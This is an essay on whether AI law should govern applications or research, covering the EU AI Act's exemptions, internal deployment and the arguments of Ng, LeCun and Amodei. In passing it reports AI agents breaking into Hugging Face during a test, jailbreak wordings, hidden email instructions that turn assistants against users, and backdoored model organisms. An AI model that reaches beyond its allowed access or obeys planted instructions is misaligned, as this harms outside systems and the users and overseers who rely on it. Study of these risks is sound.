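# Regulating AI applications but not basic research, and the distinction between near-term concerns and superintelligence risk

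## The position, its history and the terms it uses

Governments can regulate the uses of artificial intelligence (AI), such as screening job applicants or reading medical scans, or they can regulate the work of inventing, training and testing AI systems. Many AI researchers, investors and lawmakers think the law should govern uses and leave research alone. They often add that today's systems raise ordinary concerns, such as bias, fraud and job loss, and that extraordinary caution should be reserved for superintelligence, which they do not expect for a long time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

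This position combines two claims. The applications claim is that the law should regulate applications of AI and leave research alone. The superintelligence claim is that superintelligence is far off and that special caution should be reserved for it. The two claims are usually made together, but neither implies the other. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years can still oppose rules on research, for instance because no government could enforce them on laboratories abroad. Rules on how companies train models can also appeal to people who think superintelligence is a century away, because a model far short of it may help criminals break into computers.

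The superintelligence claim also combines a forecast that superintelligence is far off with a judgement that special caution should be reserved for its dangers. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, the two best-known defenders of the applications claim, accept the forecast but deny that human extinction is a reason for caution at all. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, holds nearly the reverse view. According to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek az emberi kontroll megőrzéséért* (2026), he thinks that AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, and he wants a law that applies to models before their release.

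Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, comes closest to fully holding both claims. In *AI 속도조절, 기득권 유지 의도 혼재… 터미네이터 세상 안 온다* (2026), an interview with the Seoul daily 서울신문, he argued that Korea must not slow its AI research and that AI products, like other products, must pass safety checks before they reach the market. He expects countries to set up an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency if AI one day threatens humanity as nuclear weapons do. But he holds the second claim, the distinction between near-term concerns and superintelligence risk, only loosely, since he is also sure that machines will never rule people.

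### Who has held the position

The Obama administration's report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016) included versions of both claims. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, quoted with approval its advice that "broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at this time". This advice also opposes broad regulation of practice, whereas the claim about applications invites rules on practice. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted the administration's view that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The administration estimated that general intelligence in machines was decades away. It did recommend one precaution, research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers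 of advanced AI, welcomed that recommendation in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the applications claim its clearest early statement in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society. In *Point: Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* (2018) he proposed "a middle way": no regulation of AI research, but regulation of applications in fields such as transport, medicine, politics and entertainment. His reasons were practical. Regulation is blunt and slow, nobody can say exactly what counts as AI, and research goes on in every country, so that an America that held back would fall behind. He offered five guidelines for applications:

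1. Do not weaponize AI.
2. An AI system is subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, so that nobody escapes blame by saying "the AI did it".
3. An AI system must disclose that it is not human.
4. It must not keep or pass on confidential information without the source's explicit prior approval.
5. It must not increase any bias that already exists.

Etzioni wanted existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the road-safety regulators, to apply these guidelines, and he thought a single new AI regulator would be unworkable. He conceded that the privacy guideline would need new legislation. The weapons guideline fits his scheme less well than the other four because its wording, "we should not create AI-enabled killing machines", forbids building something as well as using it. In the article, the claim about applications depends little on the claim about superintelligence.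 Etzioni called Elon Musk an alarmist, but he neither forecast superintelligence nor based his argument on such a forecast.

LeCun took the same position in June 2021, when he was Facebook's chief AI scientist and the European Union had just proposed its AI law. In *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (Barthelemy, 2021), an interview with the news agency AFP, he said he was "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology" and warned against slowing researchers down. For example, he wanted very strict rules against using face recognition to identify people as they walk through public places, but he wanted the technique to stay available in countries where people have no simple way to prove who they are to a bank.

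LeCun's testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee on 19 September 2023 was milder than his interviews. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), he said that even the most powerful systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence". He pointed out that a child quickly learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which no robot could yet do. He welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Both can apply to a model before anyone puts it to a particular use, and he did not ask the senators to confine the law to applications. He was speaking as an employee of Meta, which had already accepted a set of voluntary White House commitments. He was blunter a month later in a *Financial Times* interview, summarized in Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate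 Us* (2023), where he called regulation at that stage "counterproductive" while granting that machines would eventually become more intelligent than people.

Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the teaching company Coursera, gave the fullest version of the position in December 2023, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He distinguished applications from "technology", and compared a trained model to an electric motor. He wanted safe medical devices and fair lending software, with stricter rules for applications that carry more risk or reach more people. A chat service with 100 million users would face stricter rules than a research project with 100. He opposed licences for AI software, burdensome reporting requirements, and rules that judge a model's risk by the amount of computation used to train it.

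In the same statement Ng explained why extinction did not worry him. He multiplied three guesses: a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leading system goes wrong and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1 in 100 chance that other leading systems fail to notice or stop it, and a 1 in 100 chance that it gains the means. The product is 1 in 10 million over a hundred years. Ng called the exercise hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. The second and third guesses together lower the estimate more than the first, and they hold only if a system that has already escaped its makers' control is no better than chance at evading everyone else. Many forecasts have superintelligence arriving within a century, so Ng's confidence does not come mainly from thinking it is far off.

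Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, take a related position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter in the way electricity and the internet did, and they reject the view of AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent.

The argument had grown much louder by the autumn of 2026. In July, agents built by the AI company OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI might kill everyone, and Amodei called for slower development. Ng kept to his position. In the spring, he had urged readers of his newsletter, in a letter that traeai reposted, to support limits on harmful applications, whether or not they use AI. On 17 September, he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science", according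 to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). But he has named cybersecurity as a real risk and asked for better testing and safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*. In New Delhi on 22 October, he described the Hugging Face attack as a set of engineering problems and asked that the law hold "the humans that are driving the AI" responsible, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026).

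LeCun had by then left Meta to start AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of an action. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) put its first funding round at $1.03 billion, so he now has a commercial stake in the view that language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, cannot lead to human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) reports that at the Paris university Sciences Po on 16 September he again asked for rules on applications, in health and transport for example, under existing regulatory frameworks. It also reports his view that an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge, though not within three years, and that only such an intelligence could bring the dangers Amodei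 describes. That comes close to the full superintelligence claim. But two weeks later he told *Fortune* that he was not worried "at all" about extinction, and he blamed the Hugging Face attack on badly designed test enclosures (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul on 12 October he gave a reason not to worry that would hold however near superintelligence is. He said that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system can appear overnight (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

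Their main opponents are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who all regard the loss of human control over advanced AI as a serious danger. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley.

### From research paper to application

Etzioni wanted to protect "research", while Ng wanted to protect "technology". The two terms cover different stages in turning an idea into a product.

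AI work begins with basic research, which seeks new knowledge with no particular product or use in view and usually results in a published paper. The next stage is development, in which engineers build, train and test a model before release. To train a language model, they feed it a huge amount of text with pieces missing and have it fill in the blanks, while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its guesses. As LeCun explained to the senators, the model forms an internal representation of meaning and style through this training, which can then be used for other tasks, such as translating, sorting documents by topic or writing essays. A general-purpose model is one that people can adapt to many tasks its maker did not choose, and frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Before release, engineers train the model further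 so that it refuses dangerous requests, and testers attack it.

A company can immediately start using a finished model in-house, which is called internal deployment. Staff may have the model write software or help design the next model while the public has no access to it and may not know it exists.

Companies release models in two ways. Most keep the model on their own computers and offer access through an app or online service, so they can watch how people use it, cut off abusers and change the model later. Others publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and alter the model, and the company loses those powers. LeCun cares a good deal about such open weights. On 22 November 2026 he accused Amodei of exaggerating AI's dangers in order to make open models illegal. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reported the accusation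 alongside Amodei's statement that Anthropic has never sought a ban on open models.

An application is an AI system put to a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis, which is Ng's own example. He counts a model as technology, "essentially a piece of math", while it sits in a company's datacentre and engineers experiment on it. Once engineers build diagnostic software on the model, that software is an application. Ng's "technology" therefore includes development and much internal testing as well as basic research. A general chatbot becomes an application as soon as it is released, because the public can immediately use it for thousands of purposes.

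### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and some writers prefer "human-level AI" for much the same thing. Superintelligence is AI well beyond that level, but its definition also varies. At Sciences Po, LeCun spoke only of an intelligence superior to ours. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, doubted that humanity could control a superintelligence "1,000 times" more intelligent and capable than people in every field. Sfrijan (2026) translated his post into Romanian in *Șeful AI de la Meta, despre viitorul omenirii*. A forecast that superintelligence in Wang's sense is far off may be little help in predicting when it will arrive in LeCun's sense.

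Politicians have broadened the word's meaning further. A columnist in the Argentine newspaper *Perfil* writes in *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* that President Trump signed a decree renaming AI itself "superintelligence". Official American statements about superintelligence may therefore refer to ordinary AI systems.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a better successor, which then builds a better one in turn. People who expect this to work think superintelligence could come soon after AGI.

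### What "regulating" can mean

Laws can regulate AI lightly or heavily, and either kind can cover an application or the work that comes before it.

| Form | What the law demands | An example for applications | An example for development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell the public or the state certain facts | Etzioni's rule that a bot identify itself as a machine | A company reports the large models it is training |
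| Testing | Check for dangers, by set methods or through outsiders | Safety checks on products before sale, as Lee wants | Risk assessments of unreleased models |
| Liability | Pay for harm after it happens | A carmaker pays for a crash that its driving software caused | A laboratory pays for damage its agents do during a test |
| Licensing | Get permission first | Approval of a diagnostic device | A permit to train or release a frontier model |
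| Prohibition | Do not do it | A ban on identifying faces in public places | A ban on training above a set level of capability |

Ng supports more regulation than his attacks on it suggest. He asked the Senate to require disclosure from companies with very large audiences, so that officials, scholars and journalists could see what their products do to people. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants less regulation than Ng. Asianet Newsable reported that he believes competition and liability already give laboratories enough reason to build safely without a coordinated slowdown.

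Amodei's proposal of late November 2026 is at the other end and applies almost entirely to development. As Portfolio summarized it, companies would have to assess the risks of models they use only internally, submit to audits by the state or licensed auditors, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as in bank supervision. The authorities could block a model. Above certain capability levels, they could stop training or deployment if safeguards were inadequate, even if nobody had identified an immediate threat. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it further to develop AI capabilities. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. At about the same time, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked for common limits on superintelligence, set by comparison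 with human abilities and open to revision. They also asked for proof that safeguards are in place before a laboratory crosses the next threshold.

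## Basic research, development and application

Whether Amodei's proposal would regulate research depends on what counts as research. A company that trains a frontier model runs experiments and makes new discoveries, but it does so to sell access to the model. Officials have had to classify such mixed work before, and they wrote one test for counting national spending on science, another for deciding which American discoveries to keep from the Soviet Union, and a third for exempting laboratories from chemicals law.

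### Three tests for research

The oldest test, from the Frascati Manual of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sorts work by its aim. National statistical offices follow the manual when they measure spending on research and development. It defines basic research as experimental or theoretical work done primarily to acquire new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena and observable facts, without any particular application or use in view. Applied research is original investigation that also seeks new knowledge, but mainly for a specific practical aim. Experimental development is systematic work that draws on existing knowledge, and adds to it, to make new products or processes or improve old ones.

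General-purpose models fit this scheme awkwardly. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that nobody trains them for any specific task beyond the training exercise itself. A laboratory could therefore argue that training such a model is basic research because it has no particular application in view. But basic research must also be primarily a search for new knowledge. A company that plans to sell access to its model is making a new product, even if it cannot list what its customers will do with it.

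The publication test comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985, when his government feared that open American science was helping the Soviet military. The directive defines "fundamental research" as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. It contrasts this with proprietary research and with industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. The directive called for keeping fundamental research as free of restrictions as possible, and the American export rules that exempt university research follow the same idea. The publication test is easier to apply than the aim test because anyone can check whether a paper exists. But harmful research can also pass it, such as a paper explaining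 how to remove a model's safety training.

The scale-and-purpose test is the newest and the most tentative. The European Union's AI Act exempts "scientific research and development" without defining it. To fill the gap, Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation of 2006. REACH treats two kinds of research differently:

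- **Scientific research and development** is experimentation, analysis or chemical research under controlled conditions, with less than one tonne of a substance a year.
- **Product and process orientated research and development** is scientific work connected with developing a product or developing a substance further. It can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

Under European Chemicals Agency guidance, conditions are controlled when a laboratory takes measures to limit the exposure of people and the environment, such as admitting only qualified staff and collecting waste.

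Pistillo applies the same two criteria, scale and purpose, to AI. Work on AI is scientific if researchers do it at laboratory scale, under control, and without aiming to improve AI capabilities, AI products or the training process. Work with any of those aims is product-oriented, however original the science. A new training procedure that fixes weaknesses in current systems would be product-oriented, as would a way to get more computation from the same chips.

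Pistillo acknowledges that both criteria have weaknesses. Some pure science is done on a huge scale, such as the work of the Large Hadron Collider team whose paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson was signed by about 3,000 people. Purpose is hard to determine because a discovery made out of curiosity may be used in the next commercial model. AI also has no agreed equivalent of the one-tonne limit. The obvious candidate is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, but Ng told the Senate that computation is a poor measure of risk.

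Requiring controlled conditions may be more useful than either criterion. Pistillo suggests this requirement may explain why chemicals law is lenient towards scientific work, since an accident in a well-controlled experiment does less damage. By that standard, a large training run on isolated computers could qualify for leniency even if a small experiment with internet access did not. Calling an activity a test does not show that it is controlled, since OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face.

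### The two exemptions in the AI Act

The AI Act contains two research exemptions, in Articles 2(6) and 2(8). The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows that the 2026 amendments changed neither.

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if their makers built them "specifically" for science and science is also the "sole purpose" for which anyone puts them to use. The exemption has no time limit and lasts as long as science remains the only purpose. A likely example is the model that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. The words "specifically" and "sole" keep the exemption narrow. A commercial chatbot does not qualify, even if a biologist uses it only for science, because the company that made it built it for many other purposes as well. According to Recital 25, one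 of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, any other AI system used for research stays under the Act, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI model or system until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption covers even entirely commercial work, because recital 25 extends it to product-oriented research. Other EU law still applies. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company cannot rely on it when trying out an unfinished hiring tool on real applicants.

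The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when the model or system first becomes available on the EU market, or when someone supplies a system for its first use. The Act can then apply to the finished product. Before that point, the Act treats a company training a commercial frontier model much like a doctoral student running an experiment. However, the makers of the most capable models covered by the Act must assess serious risks over a model's whole life, including the period before release.

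Pistillo says it remains unclear whether Article 2(8) covers every step before deployment, from planning and the main training run to the later training that makes a model safer. According to Interoperable Europe, an EU website on digital public services, interested parties have also asked for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice, particularly in pre-clinical research and medical product development.

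### The dispute over internal deployment

The hardest question about these exemptions concerns internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public could use it. The research group METR estimated in May 2026 that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models. The AI Act has no explicit provision of this kind, and Pistillo, who collects these examples, says it is an open question whether the Act applies to internal deployment.

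The best argument for including internal deployment comes from the Act's definitions. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a customer for first use, or "for own use in the Union". If an AI company gives staff in its Paris office a new coding agent that no customer has seen, it seems to have put that agent into service. Other provisions support the same reading. The Act covers anyone established or located in the EU who uses an AI system in the course of work, and it covers foreign companies when the output of their systems is used in the EU. So if an American laboratory runs a research agent in California and sends the results to colleagues in Europe, the Act could apply.

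For general-purpose models, by contrast, the Act covers companies that place them on the market but does not mention putting them into service. A company could therefore argue that the Act does not cover a model it never sells. Pistillo replies that, under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, permissions and computing power to do research, so its maker will nearly always build it into a system first. The European Commission's guidelines also give the use of a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. Pistillo adds that excluding models used internally would be odd, since the Act would then cover weaker systems inside companies but exempt the most capable ones.

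The case against inclusion also has support in the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also exempts companies from the duties on models when they use their own model for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this only in a footnote, but it may be a company's best defence. This defence would depend on whether designing the next model is "essential" to the product that the company later sells. A regulator could reasonably decide that it is, but the company could answer that its old product worked well without the new research. The European Commission's plain-language summary, *Scope and objectives*, gives some support to the company's side. It describes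 the exempt period as lasting until a system or model "is released on the market", and omits the Act's other trigger, putting it into service.

A company might also claim that a model doing AI research falls under the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6). That claim looks weak for a frontier model, which has many purposes and whose research is supposed to produce better products. But companies could build a research agent around a general-purpose model and use the agent only for science. Because Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models", Pistillo accepts that a purpose-built system might qualify even if the model inside it was not built for science.

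Pistillo concludes that the Act covers most internal deployment, which is the better reading of the text for systems used by staff in Europe. This conclusion is less certain for a model that stays in an American datacentre and helps only American staff. The European officials who oversee the Act are following the issue. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the EU's AI Office presented a review of technical developments that included the automation of AI research at a meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026.

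### Six cases

The table applies the three tests to six kinds of AI work. The last column shows whether a research exemption in the AI Act would apply, assuming the work has some connection to the EU.

| Case | Aim | Publication | Scale and purpose | Exempt under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published paper on a new learning method | Basic or applied research | Research | Research, unless the method is intended for new products | Yes, before any deployment |
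| A very large training run whose model the company never releases | Development | Not research | Not research | Yes, until someone puts the model to use |
| The same model doing AI research inside the company | Mostly development | Not research | Not research | Disputed, probably not |
| A release of open weights | Not research | Arguably research | Not research | Usually not |
| A small model made to misbehave for study | Research, usually applied | Research if published | Research | Yes |
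| A hospital triage chatbot | Development, then ordinary use | Not research | Not research | Not once patients use it |

A paper on a new learning method is the easiest case to protect from regulation, though its aim can be hard to establish. Pistillo gives the example of Nested Learning, a new approach to training that Google researchers described in 2025. If an AI system came up with such a method independently and the system's developer then built its next generation of models around it, the work would look like science at the start and product development at the end. The same thing has happened without AI's help. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper mainly about translation.

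The tests conflict most over open weights. By the time a company publishes weights, the research and development are largely over, so the release fails the aim test. It also fails on scale and purpose, because strangers can run the model anywhere. The publication test might still protect it, since the company has made its result public. That is a generous reading of NSDD-189, which protects research results, because weights are closer to a finished product. Companies that publish weights also often withhold the training data that other scientists would need to repeat the work. If regulators accepted the generous reading, they would give special protection to the one kind of release that a company cannot take back. The AI Act has a separate exemption for open-source systems, but it does not cover high-risk systems or prohibited uses.

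Safety researchers call a small model made to misbehave a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. In one such experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and then checked whether ordinary safety training removed it. Others trained models on a narrow set of harmful examples to see whether the models became harmful in general. Pistillo cites model organisms as a leading example of scientific research because they are contained and do not directly improve any product. But a law that used publication as its only test for scientific research could restrict a company that studies such a model in secret, while exempting one that publishes a method for making models more capable.

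The hospital chatbot is clearly an application, but some of the work on it is research. A hospital that compares the chatbot's advice with that of its nurses and publishes the results is doing applied research on real patients. Article 2(8) would not exempt that trial, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Once the chatbot is in service, patients must be told they are dealing with a machine. If it counts as a medical device, the Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

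### Whether frontier training is basic research

Frontier training, as companies now do it, fails all three tests for basic research. They train models mainly to make a product, they keep the most valuable results to themselves, and the work is neither small nor separate from improving AI capabilities. A group of governments could come closer by funding a very large training run to learn how abilities grow with size and publishing everything. That project could pass on aim and publication and fail only on scale, as the Large Hadron Collider would.

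Members of the European Parliament are now debating almost the same question in privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives scientific research some freedom in handling personal data, including storing it for longer and, in some cases, refusing deletion requests. AI companies train models on large amounts of text that contains personal data, so they would benefit from a broad definition of scientific research. Wyber (2026) explains in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the Commission proposed one in November 2025 that includes technological development and allows for commercial motives. The two members in charge of the proposal have since put forward opposing versions. Aura Salla's follows the OECD's approach to research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's limits research to independent work in the public interest. Some amendments would confirm that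 training and testing AI can count as scientific research, while others, from far-left and far-right parties, would rule it out.

Wyber sees a tension in excluding AI development, because the Commission is also trying to attract AI researchers to Europe and treats them as a strategic asset. That is a good reason to count some AI work as research, but not to count everything AI researchers do, just as not everything a chemist does in a factory is science.

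While the politicians argue, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has issued guidelines based on six factors. They are summarized in Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026):

1. The work follows a method and a research plan.
2. It meets the ethical standards of its field.
3. Its results are open to checking, and the researchers share them as far as trade secrets allow.
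4. The researchers can make scientific choices without undue pressure.
5. The work aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, even if it also has a commercial aim.
6. It could contribute something new to science, or apply what is known in a new way.

Work that meets all six factors is presumed to be scientific research, and if it misses one, the organisation has to show why it still qualifies. A secret training run would have trouble meeting the third factor, and perhaps the fourth if there were pressure to release a product by a certain date. Still, a company has more room to argue its case under the guidelines than under NSDD-189, because the guidelines make allowances for trade secrets and commercial aims.

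### Can an unclear line still be useful?

Defenders of the applications claim can fairly reply that a line may be useful even when some cases are unclear. Many countries give tax relief for research and development, and they keep it even though their tax offices have to deal with doubtful claims. The Data Protection Board's guidelines show how a regulator can do the same for AI, by accepting the obvious cases and asking for reasons in the others. Without a definition, as Wyber points out, courts and regulators would still have to decide what counts as research, one case at a time.

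This reply answers the charge that nobody can tell research from application. The learning-method paper is clearly research and the hospital chatbot is clearly an application, even if people disagree about open weights. But the reply does not help defenders who want to exempt frontier training from regulation, because all three tests put that training outside basic research. Leaving research alone, as Etzioni wants, would then protect university laboratories and published science but still let governments regulate the training of the largest models.

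Ng's version avoids this result because he wants to protect technology, which includes development. Article 2(8) shows that a legislature can write such a rule without deciding what science is. But the usual reasons for protecting basic research, such as open publication and the free pursuit of knowledge, are much weaker for secret commercial work, so Ng needs other reasons, such as the claim that a model does no harm until somebody uses it.

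Defenders could also define applications and leave everything else unregulated. Wang and colleagues recommend rules aimed at use cases and their effects, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose for a rule to address. The AI Act already lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. Such a list is clearer than any definition of research, but it covers only the uses lawmakers thought to include, and using a model to build its successor is not on the AI Act's list.

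## The premise that harm arises in use

Ng wants to protect commercial development as well as published science, and his main reason is that a model does no harm until somebody uses it. In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A general-purpose tool is neither safe nor unsafe in itself.
2. Harm comes from particular uses of the tool.
3. The tool's maker cannot foresee those uses.
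4. Existing laws and agencies already deal with the harmful ones.
5. Therefore the law should regulate uses of the tool and leave the making of it alone.

### The motor, the hammer and the internet

Ng's example is the alternating-current motor, invented by Nikola Tesla. An engineer can build that motor into a blender or an electric car. Officials can list the benefits and dangers of either product and write rules for it, but they would struggle to do the same for a motor that might end up in either.

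Ng also applies the comparison to size. He admits that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one. But either could drive a dangerous medical device, an armed drone or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, and governments sensibly regulate devices, weapons and biological products instead of motors. He argues that a small model can likewise give bad medical advice as easily as a large one, so a model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

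Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, makes the argument from legal history. He wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter rules on building models. He points out that if someone injures another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and no special body of law dictates how to make hammers. He says the internet developed in the same way. In 1992 Congress passed a law that helped it spread but did not regulate TCP/IP, the shared rules by which computers exchange data. The protocols behind web pages and email were also unregulated, but people who broke the law online were still held responsible.

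Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, gives the boldest version of this premise. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that a model is only a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others, and that it affects nothing until somebody connects it to a system that can act. He concludes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity".

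Howard makes a stronger claim than Ng, since a single clear case of harm during development would refute it. Ng says that rules on technology are hard to write well and that applications deserve more worry, and both points could be true even if development occasionally hurt someone.

### How well the premises hold

The idea that a general-purpose tool is neither safe nor unsafe in itself is partly right. A model that writes persuasive text can serve an advertiser or a propagandist, and its developer cannot tell from the model which of them will use it. But some general-purpose tools are more dangerous than others. A car with seat belts is safer than one without, whatever the trip, and American carmakers have had to fit them since 1968. Rules on making hammers would achieve little, because a hammer's dangers are obvious and the person holding it controls them. Rules on manufacture are more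 useful when the maker can cheaply remove a danger that buyers and bystanders cannot see or control. Developers take this kind of precaution when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

A developer can measure what its model is able to do, even though it cannot foresee every use. For example, it can test before release whether the model is good at breaking into computers. That ability matters whoever the user is. Lawmakers cannot foresee every use either, so unpredictability is as much of a problem for a law that lists regulated uses as for a law on development.

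The premise about existing law is strongest for familiar wrongs. Perault says that statutes on fraud, civil rights, competition and deceptive trade practices contain no exception for AI. Laws against discrimination in lending apply whether a clerk or a program rejects the applicant. He accepts that prosecutors may need technical training, and agencies better ways to share information, to enforce these laws well. The premise is weaker when nobody chose the harmful act, as happened in July 2026.

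### The reply from Anderljung and colleagues

The first full reply to the argument was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers, some of them employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. It accepts that rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power supply, are valuable, but argues that they will probably miss some of the most serious dangers because frontier models have three features that most software lacks.

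Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have improved suddenly. The white paper acknowledges that researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Abilities can also grow after release. Users found that they could get better answers by asking a model to reason step by step, and a model with a search engine or a calculator can do things it cannot do alone.

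Dangerous abilities are also hard to contain once a model is in use. Users keep finding wordings that get past a model's refusals. Hidden instructions in an email can make an AI assistant act against its user. Developers cannot design a safeguard against a dangerous ability they do not know about.

Finally, these abilities spread. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but a finished model is far cheaper to run, which means many more people can misuse a model than can create one. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Thieves could also take a model before its developer releases it.

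Anderljung and colleagues seem to accept that harm arises in use, since in most of their examples somebody eventually does something bad with a model, but they deny that the moment of use is the best time to prevent it. A hospital or a bank will obey rules on how it uses AI, but a criminal or a hostile government will not. For the same reason, lawmakers punish bombers but also make quarry companies lock up their dynamite. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model from a laboratory, only the laboratory could have prevented the resulting harm.

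The case was partly speculative in 2023, and the white paper said that the models then in use did not yet seem to have abilities dangerous enough to qualify. OpenAI now says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, without sufficient safeguards, its models can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems.

Howard wrote his essay in response to the white paper, and he pointed out that many of its contributors had ties to OpenAI or Google. His main technical objection is that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, because anyone with the weights can retrain it for another purpose. He is right that safety can't be guaranteed, but a test can still show that a model has a dangerous skill, even if no test can prove that it lacks one. A developer that finds such a skill can delay release or guard the weights more closely.

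Howard would rather protect the places where harm could happen, such as chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA. Anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection, and some connections would need safety checks first. He expects AI to help find the weak points, because an AI system can exploit only weaknesses that AI can identify. He admits that repairing them could be a big job.

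Ng made a similar point about computer security, telling the Senate that if AI makes flaws easier to find, defenders have the advantage because they can fix them. The one realistic exception he saw was an attacker with much better AI than the defender, such as a hostile state attacking a regional bank. An unreleased model can create this imbalance because nobody but its developer can use it to prepare.

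### When a model stops resembling a tool

A motor on a workbench does nothing until somebody switches it on, and even then it only turns, but a virus can infect a technician and spread through a city without anyone putting it to use. Governments therefore regulate the laboratories that study dangerous viruses as well as the people who might make weapons from them.

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to pursue a goal over many steps. It resembles the motor in some ways and the pathogen in others.

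| | Motor | Pathogen | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it hurt outsiders while researchers are still studying it? | Rarely | Yes, if it escapes | Yes, if it can reach other computers |
| Does it choose its own means to an end? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it copy itself? | No | Yes | Only with access to its weights and enough computing power |
| Can its maker stop it? | Yes, by switching it off | Often not, once it spreads | Usually, while it runs on the maker's computers |

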